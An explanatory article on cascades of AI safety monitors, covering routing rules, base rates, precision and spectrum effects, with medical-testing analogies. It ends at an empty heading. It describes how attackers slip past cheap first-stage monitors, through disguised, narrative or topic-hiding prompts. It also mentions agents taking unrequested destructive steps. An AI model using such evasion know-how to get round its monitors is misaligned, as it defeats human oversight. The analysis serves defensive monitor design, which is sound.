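# Selection effects in cascaded safety filters and what they do to monitor calibration

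## How a cascade of safety monitors works

A safety monitor is a program that checks an AI system's traffic for signs of harm while the system is in use. Developers run monitors alongside large language models because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal training. The most accurate monitors tend to be expensive to run, so developers often arrange several monitors in a cascade, a sequence in which each stage's result determines which items the next stage examines. A cheap monitor screens all the traffic, and a more expensive one judges only part of it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published designs of this kind.

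### From input to flag

A monitor takes one item, which may be a single prompt, a prompt together with the model's response, or the whole record of an agent's work. It computes a score, usually a number that rises with the suspicion of harm, and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule for a monitor on Google's Gemini models, where the system can respond to a score above the threshold by running a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate text. The choice of countermeasure is a separate decision, and the system may block the response, pause it, alert a person or hand the item to another monitor.

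Some monitors return a verdict without a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust. Others score a response repeatedly while the model is still writing it, and flag the whole response if any score crosses the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a safe sequence triggers the alarm in at least one step. If the threshold is fixed, each additional step of a harmless response adds another chance of a false alarm.

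Harm can come from a user who wants help with a weapon or a break-in, or from the model itself, when an agent takes a destructive step that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate monitors for the two. In counting errors, both are attacks, meaning items that the monitor should flag.

### The kinds of monitor

The activation probe is the kind of monitor that needs the least computation. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives an example in which a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a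 word). A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Probes can be fragile, however. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalize well to very long ones.

A small classifier is a separate language model, usually much smaller than the one it guards, that developers train on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that classifiers trained on labelled examples never receive the written policy they enforce. They infer the policy from the labels, so developers have to retrain them when it changes.

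A reasoning model reads the policy along with the content, works through the case in writing and then gives a conclusion, so developers can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. This reasoning takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of the service. OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its openly released reasoning monitor.

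Human reviewers come last because there are few of them and they read slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes two arrangements. Accounts that cross a defined level of cyber risk may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. A monitor also grades transcripts from the company's own coding agents for severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly read those graded 3 or 4. Human reviewers are therefore another stage of the cascade, working on what the software has selected.

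### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose that a monitor screens 1,000 items, of which 20 are attacks, with the following result.

| | Attacks | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of attacks among the items that the monitor receives, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Recall is called sensitivity in medicine, and some AI papers report its complement, the miss rate, which *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines as missed attacks divided by all attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. One minus this rate is called specificity in medicine. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

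Recall and the false positive rate each depend on a single column of the table, so neither would change if ten times as many harmless items of the same sort arrived. Precision would fall steeply, because it depends on the top row, which includes both columns.

A monitor is well calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match the actual frequency of attacks, so that about 30% of items scored near 0.3 are attacks. If the monitor in the table gave each of its 67 flagged items a score of 0.9, it would be badly overconfident on this traffic, since only 27% of them are attacks. Engineers also speak of calibrating a threshold, which means setting it so that the monitor flags a chosen share of items. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, calibrate several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. The scores of a monitor calibrated this way may or may not be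 accurate as probabilities.

### Why most alarms are false

A false positive rate of 5% sounds low, and yet nearly three quarters of the flags in the table are wrong. The reason is that harmless items outnumber attacks by 49 to 1. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The relation is easier to handle as odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that an item is an attack are 20 to 980. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, here 0.90/0.05 = 18, giving 18 to 49. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, the same monitor would have a precision of 95%. With one attack per thousand items, its precision would be 1.8%. For half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence, with the same recall, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

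*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct before it happens, refers to the mistake of ignoring how rare misconduct is as the base-rate fallacy, an old term from psychology. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors that detect rogue agents. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. On a test set in which 8.1% of the cases are rogue, its precision is about 60%. If only one case in a thousand were rogue, the same two rates would give a precision of less than 2%.

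*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a worse result for a detector that looks good on the usual summary measure, AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector reaches 0.879. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1% prevalence, the calculated precision is 0.4%. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a detector can score well on it even when almost all of its alerts are false.

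It is hard to know how rare attacks are in practice. *PreAct-Bench* uses a prevalence of 8%, close to *StepShield*'s, but bases it on the rate of malicious user queries, which it notes is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Production rates can be far lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. The two figures do not conflict, because harassment in chat and sabotage by an agent are different events, but a monitor that looks usable at 8% can be useless at a rate about 900 times lower. The forecast relies on automatic labels, which OpenAI cautions may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When a behaviour is rare, false positives can outnumber true ones in a measurement, as they can in a monitor's alarms.

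False alarms burden both users and reviewers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. On a service with a million exchanges a day, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate that blocked everything it flagged would turn away about 50,000 harmless exchanges. Sending flagged exchanges to human reviewers instead shifts the burden to them, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* notes that too many false alarms can overwhelm reviewers.

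### What a second stage saves

A cascade eases the problem because a flag from the first stage does not have to block anyone. In Anthropic's 2026 design, by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage sends flagged exchanges to a second classifier instead of refusing them, so it can raise many false alarms without harming users. But an attack that the first stage clears never reaches the second. This is why OpenAI uses small, fast, high-recall classifiers to choose what its reasoning monitor will review.

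The saving in computation follows from a short formula, which Cunningham and colleagues give in their earlier work on probes:

total cost = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost.

They calculate the share of items the first stage passes on from harmless items only, because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of production traffic. When attacks are that rare, the share of all traffic passed on nearly equals the first stage's false positive rate. For example, if one item in a thousand is an attack, a first stage with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate passes on 5.1% of the traffic.

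The figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* fit the formula well. In the first of its two cascades, the first-stage classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on roughly 10% of the traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, matching the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Using a stricter first-stage threshold to halve the share passed on would reduce the total only to 0.38.

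The larger reduction in compute came from replacing the first stage with a probe in the production version. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the total is roughly 0.055. That is about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports. The developers tested this version for a month by shadow scoring, which means running a monitor on traffic without acting on its results. The whole cascade flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one for every 110 that the probe passed on. Kramár and colleagues report a similar reduction at Google DeepMind, using a cascade that consults a large model only when the probe is uncertain. This cascade can consult the large model on fewer than 10% of items and still miss fewer attacks than the large model alone.

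OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra has two tiers. A fast topical classifier checks whether a conversation is about one of two sensitive areas, biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Whatever it flags goes to a reasoning model, which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Because the first tier sorts by subject, it can pass on a student's question about viruses as well as a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for jailbreak attempts directly.

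In all these designs, developers have to measure the second monitor's error rates and set its threshold, and the natural way is to run it by itself. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the second classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when used independently. In service, the classifier received only the traffic that the first stage had flagged, about a tenth of the total. In the table's example, the second monitor would be tested on 1,000 items containing 20 attacks but used on 67 items containing 18, and the other 49 are harmless items that the first monitor wrongly flagged. The central question about cascades is how much a monitor's recall, its false positive rate and the meaning of its scores change between the population it was tested on and the one selected by the stage before it.

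## What the first stage leaves for the second

How far the two populations differ depends on which items the first stage passes on. In the example of 1,000 items, it passed on the 67 it had flagged. A first stage can instead pass on the items it has not flagged. The second monitor then receives the attacks that the first stage missed and the harmless items that it judged correctly.

### Three routing rules

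Under an escalation rule, the first stage clears what looks harmless and sends what looks suspicious to the second, so the cascade flags an item only if both stages flag it. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's misuse monitor work this way. Under a blocking rule, the first stage blocks what looks clearly harmful and sends everything else to the second, so the cascade flags an item if either stage flags it.

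Under a three-way rule, the first stage blocks items that score above an upper threshold, clears items that score below a lower one and sends on only the uncertain items in between. Kramár and colleagues use this rule for their cascade of a probe and a large model. In the rule's simplest version, the two thresholds are equally far from a single cut-off, but they can also be set separately. Cunningham and colleagues, whose early probe cascade used an escalation rule, suggested the three-way rule as a likely improvement.

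Medical statisticians know all three rules under other names. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) calls the escalation rule "test if positive" and the blocking rule "test if negative". In screening for latent tuberculosis, a clinic may give everyone a skin test and run a blood test only on people whose skin test is positive, a sequence that *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) cites as typical. A breast cancer trial that Ringham and colleagues analyse followed the "test if negative" rule, using magnetic resonance imaging to look for cancers in breasts that had appeared normal on a mammogram.

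Each rule has a second name, based on the result that ends testing. "Test if positive" is called "believe the negative", because a negative first result is final. "Test if negative" is called "believe the positive", and the three-way rule is called "believe the extreme".

The rules send very different shares of cases to the second stage. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the share that reaches a second test. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f as before, this share is πr + (1 − π)f under an escalation rule and π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f) under a blocking rule. When attacks are rare and f is small, the second expression is close to 1. A blocking rule therefore saves almost no computation, and a developer who wants to run a compute-intensive monitor on a small part of the traffic needs one of the other two rules.

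### From pass rates to case mix

Each rule's effect on prevalence follows from two pass rates. If the first stage passes on a share s of the attacks and a share t of the harmless items, the odds that a passed item is an attack are the original odds multiplied by s/t.

| Rule | Items passed on | Factor applied to the odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Flagged | r / f |
| Blocking | Not flagged | (1 − r) / (1 − f) |
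| Three-way | Between the thresholds | (r₁ − r₂) / (f₁ − f₂) |

In the last row, r₁ and f₁ are the recall and false positive rate at the lower threshold, and r₂ and f₂ are the same rates at the upper one. Any monitor that does better than guessing has a recall above its false positive rate, so an escalation rule always raises prevalence and a blocking rule always lowers it.

The same reasoning applies to case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases among the attacks and among the harmless items. If one kind of attack makes up a share w of all attacks, and the first stage passes on a share s of all attacks and a share s′ of that kind, then that kind makes up ws′/s of the attacks that reach the second stage. Its share rises if the first stage passes it on more often than the average attack, and falls if it passes it on less often. The same formula holds for harmless items, with their own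 pass rates.

Under an escalation rule, the first stage passes on only the items it flags. The second stage therefore receives a larger share of the attacks that the first stage detects most reliably and of the harmless items that it most often mistakes for attacks. A blocking rule reverses both effects.

### One million exchanges

An invented example shows the size of these shifts. A service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, 60 blatant and 40 disguised. Of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, 979,900 are ordinary and 20,000 concern sensitive topics, as when a student asks about viruses.

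Under the escalation rule, stage one flags 99% of the blatant attacks, 50% of the disguised ones, 60% of the sensitive harmless exchanges and 1% of the ordinary ones. Under the blocking rule, it uses a stricter threshold and blocks 80% of the blatant attacks, 5% of the disguised ones, 0.1% of the sensitive harmless exchanges and none of the ordinary ones. The three-way rule uses both thresholds. The table gives the average number of exchanges that reach stage two, so some counts are fractions.

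| | All traffic | Escalation | Blocking | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant attacks | 60 | 59.4 | 12 | 11.4 |
| Disguised attacks | 40 | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Sensitive harmless | 20,000 | 12,000 | 19,980 | 11,980 |
| Ordinary harmless | 979,900 | 9,799 | 979,900 | 9,799 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 21,878 | 999,930 | 21,808 |
| Prevalence | 0.010% | 0.363% | 0.005% | 0.135% |
| Disguised, as share of attacks | 40% | 25% | 76% | 61% |
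| Sensitive, as share of harmless | 2% | 55% | 2% | 55% |

The escalation rule raises the prevalence of attacks about 36-fold, but they still make up only one in 275 of the items that stage two receives. In Anthropic's production system, the cascade flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on, which suggests that attacks were similarly rare among those exchanges unless the system missed most of them.

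The first stage changes the mix of harmless items more than the mix of attacks. Harmless exchanges on sensitive topics are rare in the full traffic, but they are the typical harmless item at stage two under either the escalation rule or the three-way rule. Measurements on real probes show a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flags 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. If such questions made up 2% of harmless traffic, they would make up about 16% of the harmless items that this probe flagged, an eightfold increase, though smaller than the one in the invented example.

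### Whether later monitors receive harder attacks

Under the blocking rule, later monitors in a cascade face harder attacks because earlier ones have already stopped most of the easy ones. In the example, stage one stops 48 of the 60 blatant attacks but only 2 of the 40 disguised ones, so disguised attacks rise from 40% of all attacks to 76% of those that stage two must catch.

The escalation rule has the opposite effect. Stage one clears 20.6 attacks on average, 20 of them disguised. Stage two never receives these, and the attacks it does receive are mostly blatant. A developer who saw stage two catch nearly every attack it received could easily conclude that it handles difficult attacks well, even though few had reached it.

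The assumption may come partly from cascades in computer vision, where it is correct for one of the two classes. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a fast cascaded object detector for images. When a cascade discards image regions that look like background, the background regions that survive are the ones that most resemble the object, so later stages face harder negatives. The same is true of harmless exchanges under an escalation rule, but not of attacks.

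The three-way rule falls between the two, and whether it raises or lowers the share of disguised attacks depends on the thresholds. With the example's thresholds, disguised attacks rise to 61% of the attacks that reach stage two. If the upper threshold were so high that stage one blocked only 30% of blatant attacks and 1% of disguised ones, the disguised share would fall to 32%. In both cases stage one clears the same 20 disguised attacks, so even when stage two receives harder attacks than the traffic average, it never receives the ones stage one is worst at detecting.

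The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected misses 2.4% of attacks that use published jailbreaks and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives. If traffic contained equal numbers of the two and the probe passed on only what it flagged, narratives would make up 37% of the attacks reaching the second stage. If the probe instead blocked what it flagged and passed on the rest, they would make up 95%.

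The effect on attacks also depends on how many the first stage misses. If stage one in the example flagged 95% of disguised attacks instead of 50%, the escalation rule would reduce their share only from 40% to 39%. The harmless items would change as much as before. Developers aim for such a first stage. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming collections, which testers had produced by trying to break the safeguards.

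That protects the case mix only for attacks that resemble the collected ones. In their earlier work on probes, Cunningham and colleagues warned that an attacker who can make the weak model certain that a prompt is harmless will keep the prompt from reaching the strong model. Attackers who succeed at this lower the first stage's recall on the attacks they go on to use.

### A first stage that sorts by topic

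The argument so far assumes that the first stage detects harm, but OpenAI's first stage detects subject matter. The July 2025 *ChatGPT Agent* system card gives figures for an early version of OpenAI's topic classifier, limited to biology. OpenAI set the threshold to reach at least 95% recall for biology-related content. On a sample built to represent production traffic, the classifier had 96% recall and 74% precision.

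How an escalation rule affects the mix of attacks reaching stage two depends on what a disguise hides. Suppose stage one in the example flagged 96% of everything on a sensitive topic, harmful or harmless, and 1% of ordinary exchanges. If the disguised attacks concealed only the user's purpose, for instance by posing as coursework, stage one would flag them as often as the blatant ones. It would send 96 of the 100 attacks to stage two, and 40% of these would be disguised, as in the full traffic, so the attacks would be no harder or easier overall. Sensitive exchanges, however, would rise to 66% of the harmless items that reach stage two.

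Some disguises also hide the topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, and others who used riddles and metaphors. If half of the disguised attacks in the example escaped the topic classifier this way, the disguised share at stage two would fall to 25%, the same as with a first stage that looks for harm.

OpenAI's 96% recall figure cannot show which case applies, because it covers biology content in general. Attacks are a tiny part of that content, so the classifier could miss most of them without visibly changing the figure.

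The design for GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI runs two types of topic classifier in its first tier, one of them based on the model's activations, and sends anything that either flags to a reasoning monitor. For higher-risk uses, a separate set of activation classifiers checks for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content, and sends the conversations it flags to the same monitor. The monitor receives one stream selected by topic and another selected by apparent harm, and the case mix of the attacks it receives depends on the size of each stream.

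### The model's own refusals

The guarded model is another stage, though it usually isn't counted as one. It refuses many harmful requests before any monitor has to act, which is close to applying a blocking rule. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent's safety training without the other safeguards. With training alone, 87.9% of responses were safe on prompts from experienced red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields, and 96.9% were safe on a filtered set of risky prompts resembling production traffic. OpenAI describes the remainder as the cases in which the other safeguards are needed.

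A refusal differs from a block in one respect. The exchange can still reach a monitor that reads both the prompt and the response, but it no longer contains anything harmful. In the table of errors it moves from the column for attacks to the column for harmless items. (A monitor that judges prompts alone would still count it as an attack.)

Suppose the model in the example refuses 80% of blatant attacks and 5% of disguised ones, the same rates as the blocking rule. Then 12 blatant and 38 disguised attacks get through. If stage one flags each kind at its usual rate, the escalation rule passes on 11.9 blatant attacks and 19 disguised ones. Disguised attacks make up 62% of the attacks that reach stage two, almost the same share as under the three-way rule.

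The attacks that reach the second monitor are now harder than those that users attempted, of which 40% were disguised, but easier than those that got past the model, of which 76% were disguised. The escalation rule passes easier attacks from one monitor to the next, but refusals earlier in the chain can outweigh that effect.

The strength of this hidden stage varies widely between models. On a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The monitors behind Sol would be left with 94.2% of the set, and those behind Astra with 2.7%. This contrast overstates the difference in ordinary use, because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. But *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models from across the industry on dangerous and harmless biology requests, and found that their rates of compliance with the dangerous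 ones differed by more than 90 percentage points. A developer who moves a monitor unchanged from one model to another may therefore be giving it a very different set of attacks.

Refusals can also shape test sets. In their early probe work, Cunningham and colleagues used about 2,500 harmful test inputs that had drawn a harmful response from a model, and so had already passed the hidden stage of refusal. They combined these with about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, which they had not filtered this way. Recall on the combined set averages over the two populations, and a deployed monitor may face a different mixture.

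### Hard for which monitor

In the example, a disguised attack is one that stage one flags only half the time. Such an attack may still be easy for stage two to detect. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt, and it missed 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier, missed 6% of those attacks and 8.6% of short ones.

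If that probe screened traffic for Gemini 2.5 Flash under an escalation rule, almost none of the long attacks would reach Flash, the stronger model. The attacks that did reach it would be the ones that are easy for the probe. On average, they would be slightly harder for Flash than the full mix of attacks in the traffic, because the probe would have removed a kind of attack that Flash handles well.

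Selection by one monitor therefore makes the next monitor's task easier or harder only to the extent that the same items are difficult for both. Developers can influence this overlap through training and their choice of monitors. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so an attack that the probe barely flags may be easy for the classifier behind it to catch.

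## Why a monitor's accuracy depends on the cases it receives

A monitor's recall and false positive rate can change when a developer moves it from standalone testing to the second stage of a cascade, even if its weights and threshold stay the same. Both rates are averages over the items the monitor receives, and the first stage changes which items those are.

### Two averages

Suppose that attacks come in several kinds. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the attacks, and the monitor flags a share rₖ of that kind, then

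recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The false positive rate is likewise an average over the kinds of harmless item, weighted by each kind's share of the harmless items. It can change even when the rate for each kind stays fixed, because the shares can change.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flags 97.6% of attacks that use published jailbreaks and 57.5% of attacks rewritten as narratives. Its recall over the two kinds is 93.6% if narratives are a tenth of all attacks and 61.5% if they are nine tenths. It also flags harmless cybersecurity questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts. If such questions rose from 2% to 55% of harmless items, as sensitive exchanges do under the escalation rule in the traffic example, its false positive rate would rise from 0.8% to 4.0%.

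In medical statistics, a spectrum effect is a change in a test's recall or false positive rate caused by a change in the mix of cases. An earlier stage in a cascade can change that mix, so a monitor needs two sets of error rates. Stand-alone rates are measured with the monitor running on all traffic, and conditional rates are measured only on the items that an earlier stage passed on.

A change in prevalence alone affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate. For example, a first stage that discarded half of the harmless items at random would leave both rates unchanged. Feinstein pointed out in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (1975) that investigators can therefore obtain almost any precision by choosing how many sick and healthy people to test. Even a coin toss reaches 91% precision with 100 sick people and 10 healthy ones. Recall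 and the false positive rate became popular because the sizes of the groups do not affect them, but Feinstein warned that the composition of the groups does.

### How physicians found the effect

Feinstein imagined a cancer test whose result actually depends on the patient's nutrition. An investigator tries it on hospital patients with advanced cancer, who are often malnourished, and on the hospital's secretaries and technicians, who are not. Both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate look very low. But in general use, the test misses early cancers in well-fed people and raises false alarms for malnourished patients with strokes or lung disease. Feinstein proposed calculating the rates twice, once for people screened without any suspicion of disease and once for people already suspected of having it. These two sets of rates correspond closely to the stand-alone and conditional rates of a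 monitor behind an escalation rule.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many diagnostic tests that first looked promising had proved worthless. One of the two causes they identified was that investigators had tried the tests on too narrow a range of people with and without the disease, which made both error rates look lower than they were. Their examples included the carcinoembryonic antigen test, once a promising blood test for cancer.

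The problem persists in studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the two groups as the "sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", and notes that developers of AI imaging tools still commonly use this design for early validation. Testing a safety monitor on blatant attacks and everyday conversation would similarly overstate its accuracy.

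The medical study closest to an escalation rule is *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), which examined a urine dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 patients at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before each test, the clinician recorded how likely an infection seemed. The dipstick had a recall of 92% among the 107 patients whom clinicians thought more likely than not to be infected, and 56% among the other 259. The lower figure is very uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval (3% to 79%) is still entirely below that of the higher figure (82% to 98%). If the clinic had tested only the suspicious cases, its records would have shown that the dipstick found nearly every infection.

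*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why this happens with a simple model. Disease is a matter of degree, and diagnosis depends on a cutoff. For example, a person counts as diabetic if their fasting glucose is at or above 7.0 mmol/L. The test measures the underlying quantity with some error, so most of its mistakes concern people near the cutoff. A population with many such people produces many mistakes, however good the test is. The harmfulness of requests is often a matter of degree too, and a policy has to set a cutoff.

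The model also separates the effect of case mix from that of prevalence. In one simulated population, values cluster around a single average. In another, they form two well-separated groups, as they might if investigators took the sick from a hospital and the healthy from the community. In both populations, 20% of people have the disease, but the first has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, while the second has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%.

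Correcting a published precision for local prevalence isn't enough, because recall and the false positive rate also depend on which cases were tested. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a family doctor whose patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection 10% of the time. In one report, which compared ear, nose and throat patients with orthopaedic patients, a test for infection had 97% recall and a 3% false positive rate. In another, based on the general population, it had 72% recall and an 8% false positive rate. At 10% prevalence, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and 50% using the second's.

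### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

Many authors call everything described so far "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation is real and needn't come from a badly designed study. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) follows earlier work by Goehring and colleagues in giving the two terms separate meanings. A spectrum effect is any difference in recall or false positive rate between groups. It becomes a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, the factors by which a result multiplies the odds of disease (r/f for a flag).

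Recall and the false positive rate can rise together and leave their ratio almost unchanged. A flag is then about as strong evidence as it was before, and a developer who used the old ratio would judge its strength with little error.

Elie and Coste applied the framework to the cervical smear test in 1,781 women, all of whom also had the more thorough examination used as the reference. Some were attending routine screening. Others were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had looked abnormal, so the same kind of test had already selected them for escalation.

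| | Screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Prevalence of disease | 5% | 62% |
| Recall | 70% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 40% |
| Factor by which a positive smear multiplies the odds | 12.3 | 2.3 |

This is a large spectrum bias. At the clinic's prevalence, the factor from screening would imply that 95% of positive smears were correct, but the actual figure is about 79%.

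Selection was not the only cause. The pathologists who produced these results knew each woman's setting and history. When others read the slides without that information, the false positive rate rose only from 8% in screening to 23% in the clinic, and in the full statistical model the setting no longer affected the likelihood ratios. Similarly, when a reasoning monitor receives the first stage's verdict along with the conversation, its rates may shift both because the items differ and because the verdict changes how it reads them.

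Recall and the false positive rate rose after referral for the smear and the dipstick, but this does not happen with every test. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) pooled 156 studies of 13 tests and compared patients before and after referral to a specialist. Seven tests had higher recall and a higher false positive rate before referral, the reverse of the pattern textbooks commonly describe. The other six followed neither pattern.

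Much of this may have little to do with case mix. General practitioners who fear missing a cancer may call a result positive on weaker evidence than specialists do, and ultrasound operators differ in experience. A classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't vary in these ways. The comparisons were also between different studies, some of them small, and none tested the same patients in both settings. Vijfschagt and colleagues acknowledge that larger analyses have linked higher prevalence to higher recall and a higher false positive rate.

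One of their explanations does apply to monitors. Specialists may receive more of the equivocal cases, which are hard to judge whether or not the patient is ill. Such a clinic resembles the second stage under a three-way rule rather than an escalation rule, so there is no reason to expect its recall to rise. The direction of the change depends on the routing rule.

### Tuberculosis tests in sequence

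Tuberculosis screening normally uses at least two tests in a row. In *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) examine how each test affects the next. They model a cheap tongue swab test that detects the bacteria only when there are many in the airways, and they judge its accuracy against a laboratory culture of the patient's sputum.

| People tested | Share of culture-positive cases that the swab finds |
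|---|---|
| General population | 33% |
| People with a cough | 55% |
| People seeking care for symptoms | 68% |

The swab's detection limit is the same in every row. Its recall doubles because people with more bacteria tend to have worse symptoms, so after each selection by symptoms, the remaining cases are easier to detect. The swab is hypothetical, and the figures combine a national survey in Kenya with published accuracy studies to show how large the effect could plausibly be.

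Population surveys have directly measured the correlation between tuberculosis symptoms and smear results. Among people with culture-positive tuberculosis, 42% reported symptoms and 41% had bacteria visible under a microscope in a sputum smear. If the two were independent, 17% would have had both, but 22% did. The smear therefore detects 41% of all cases but about 52% of those with symptoms.

Tests that measure quite different things can also be correlated, because severe disease shows up in many ways at once. A C-reactive protein test measures a general marker of inflammation in the blood and does not test for bacteria. At a standard cut-off, it detected 91% of cases with a high bacterial load in the sputum but only 47% of those with a low one. Software that reads chest X-rays detected 96% and 82%, respectively.

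An escalation rule flags a case only if both tests do, so the share of cases it finds depends on how often the two tests detect the same ones. Kendall and colleagues illustrate this with two tests that each detect half of all cases. If the tests are independent, both detect the same case 25% of the time. In their correlated example, this rises to 41%, so the sequence finds more cases even though each test still detects only half. Under a blocking rule, where a positive result on either test is enough, the same correlation lowers the share found from 75% to 59%.

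Among people without the disease, overlap between two tests' errors increases false diagnoses. Suppose a chest X-ray wrongly flags 20% of these people and Xpert, a molecular test on sputum, wrongly flags 1%. If the errors are independent, giving Xpert only to people with abnormal X-rays produces two false diagnoses per 1,000 people. But healed tuberculosis can leave both scars that show on an X-ray and bacterial DNA that triggers Xpert. If half of Xpert's false positives, instead of a fifth, occur in people with abnormal X-rays, the number rises to five per 1,000, and Xpert's false positive rate among the people it tests is 2.5%, not 1%. Three extra false diagnoses per 1,000 people is a serious increase in a population where only ten per 1,000 have tuberculosis.

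Correlation between two tests in sequence raises their combined recall and lowers their combined specificity, because a case flagged by one test is more likely than average to be flagged by the other. The ideal pair of monitors for an escalation rule would flag the same attacks but wrongly flag different harmless items.

Kendall and colleagues also note that recall depends on what counts as a case. Among people seeking care, their swab detects 68% of the cases that culture detects but 80% of those that Xpert detects. If every positive swab will be retested with Xpert, the 80% figure is more useful, because catching a case that Xpert would then miss doesn't change the final result. They suggest setting two targets for a screening test, such as detecting 70% of all cases and 90% of those that the confirmatory test would detect. The equivalent of the second target for a first-stage monitor is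 its recall on the attacks that the second stage would flag, which can be much higher than its recall on all attacks.

### Selecting on a correlated score

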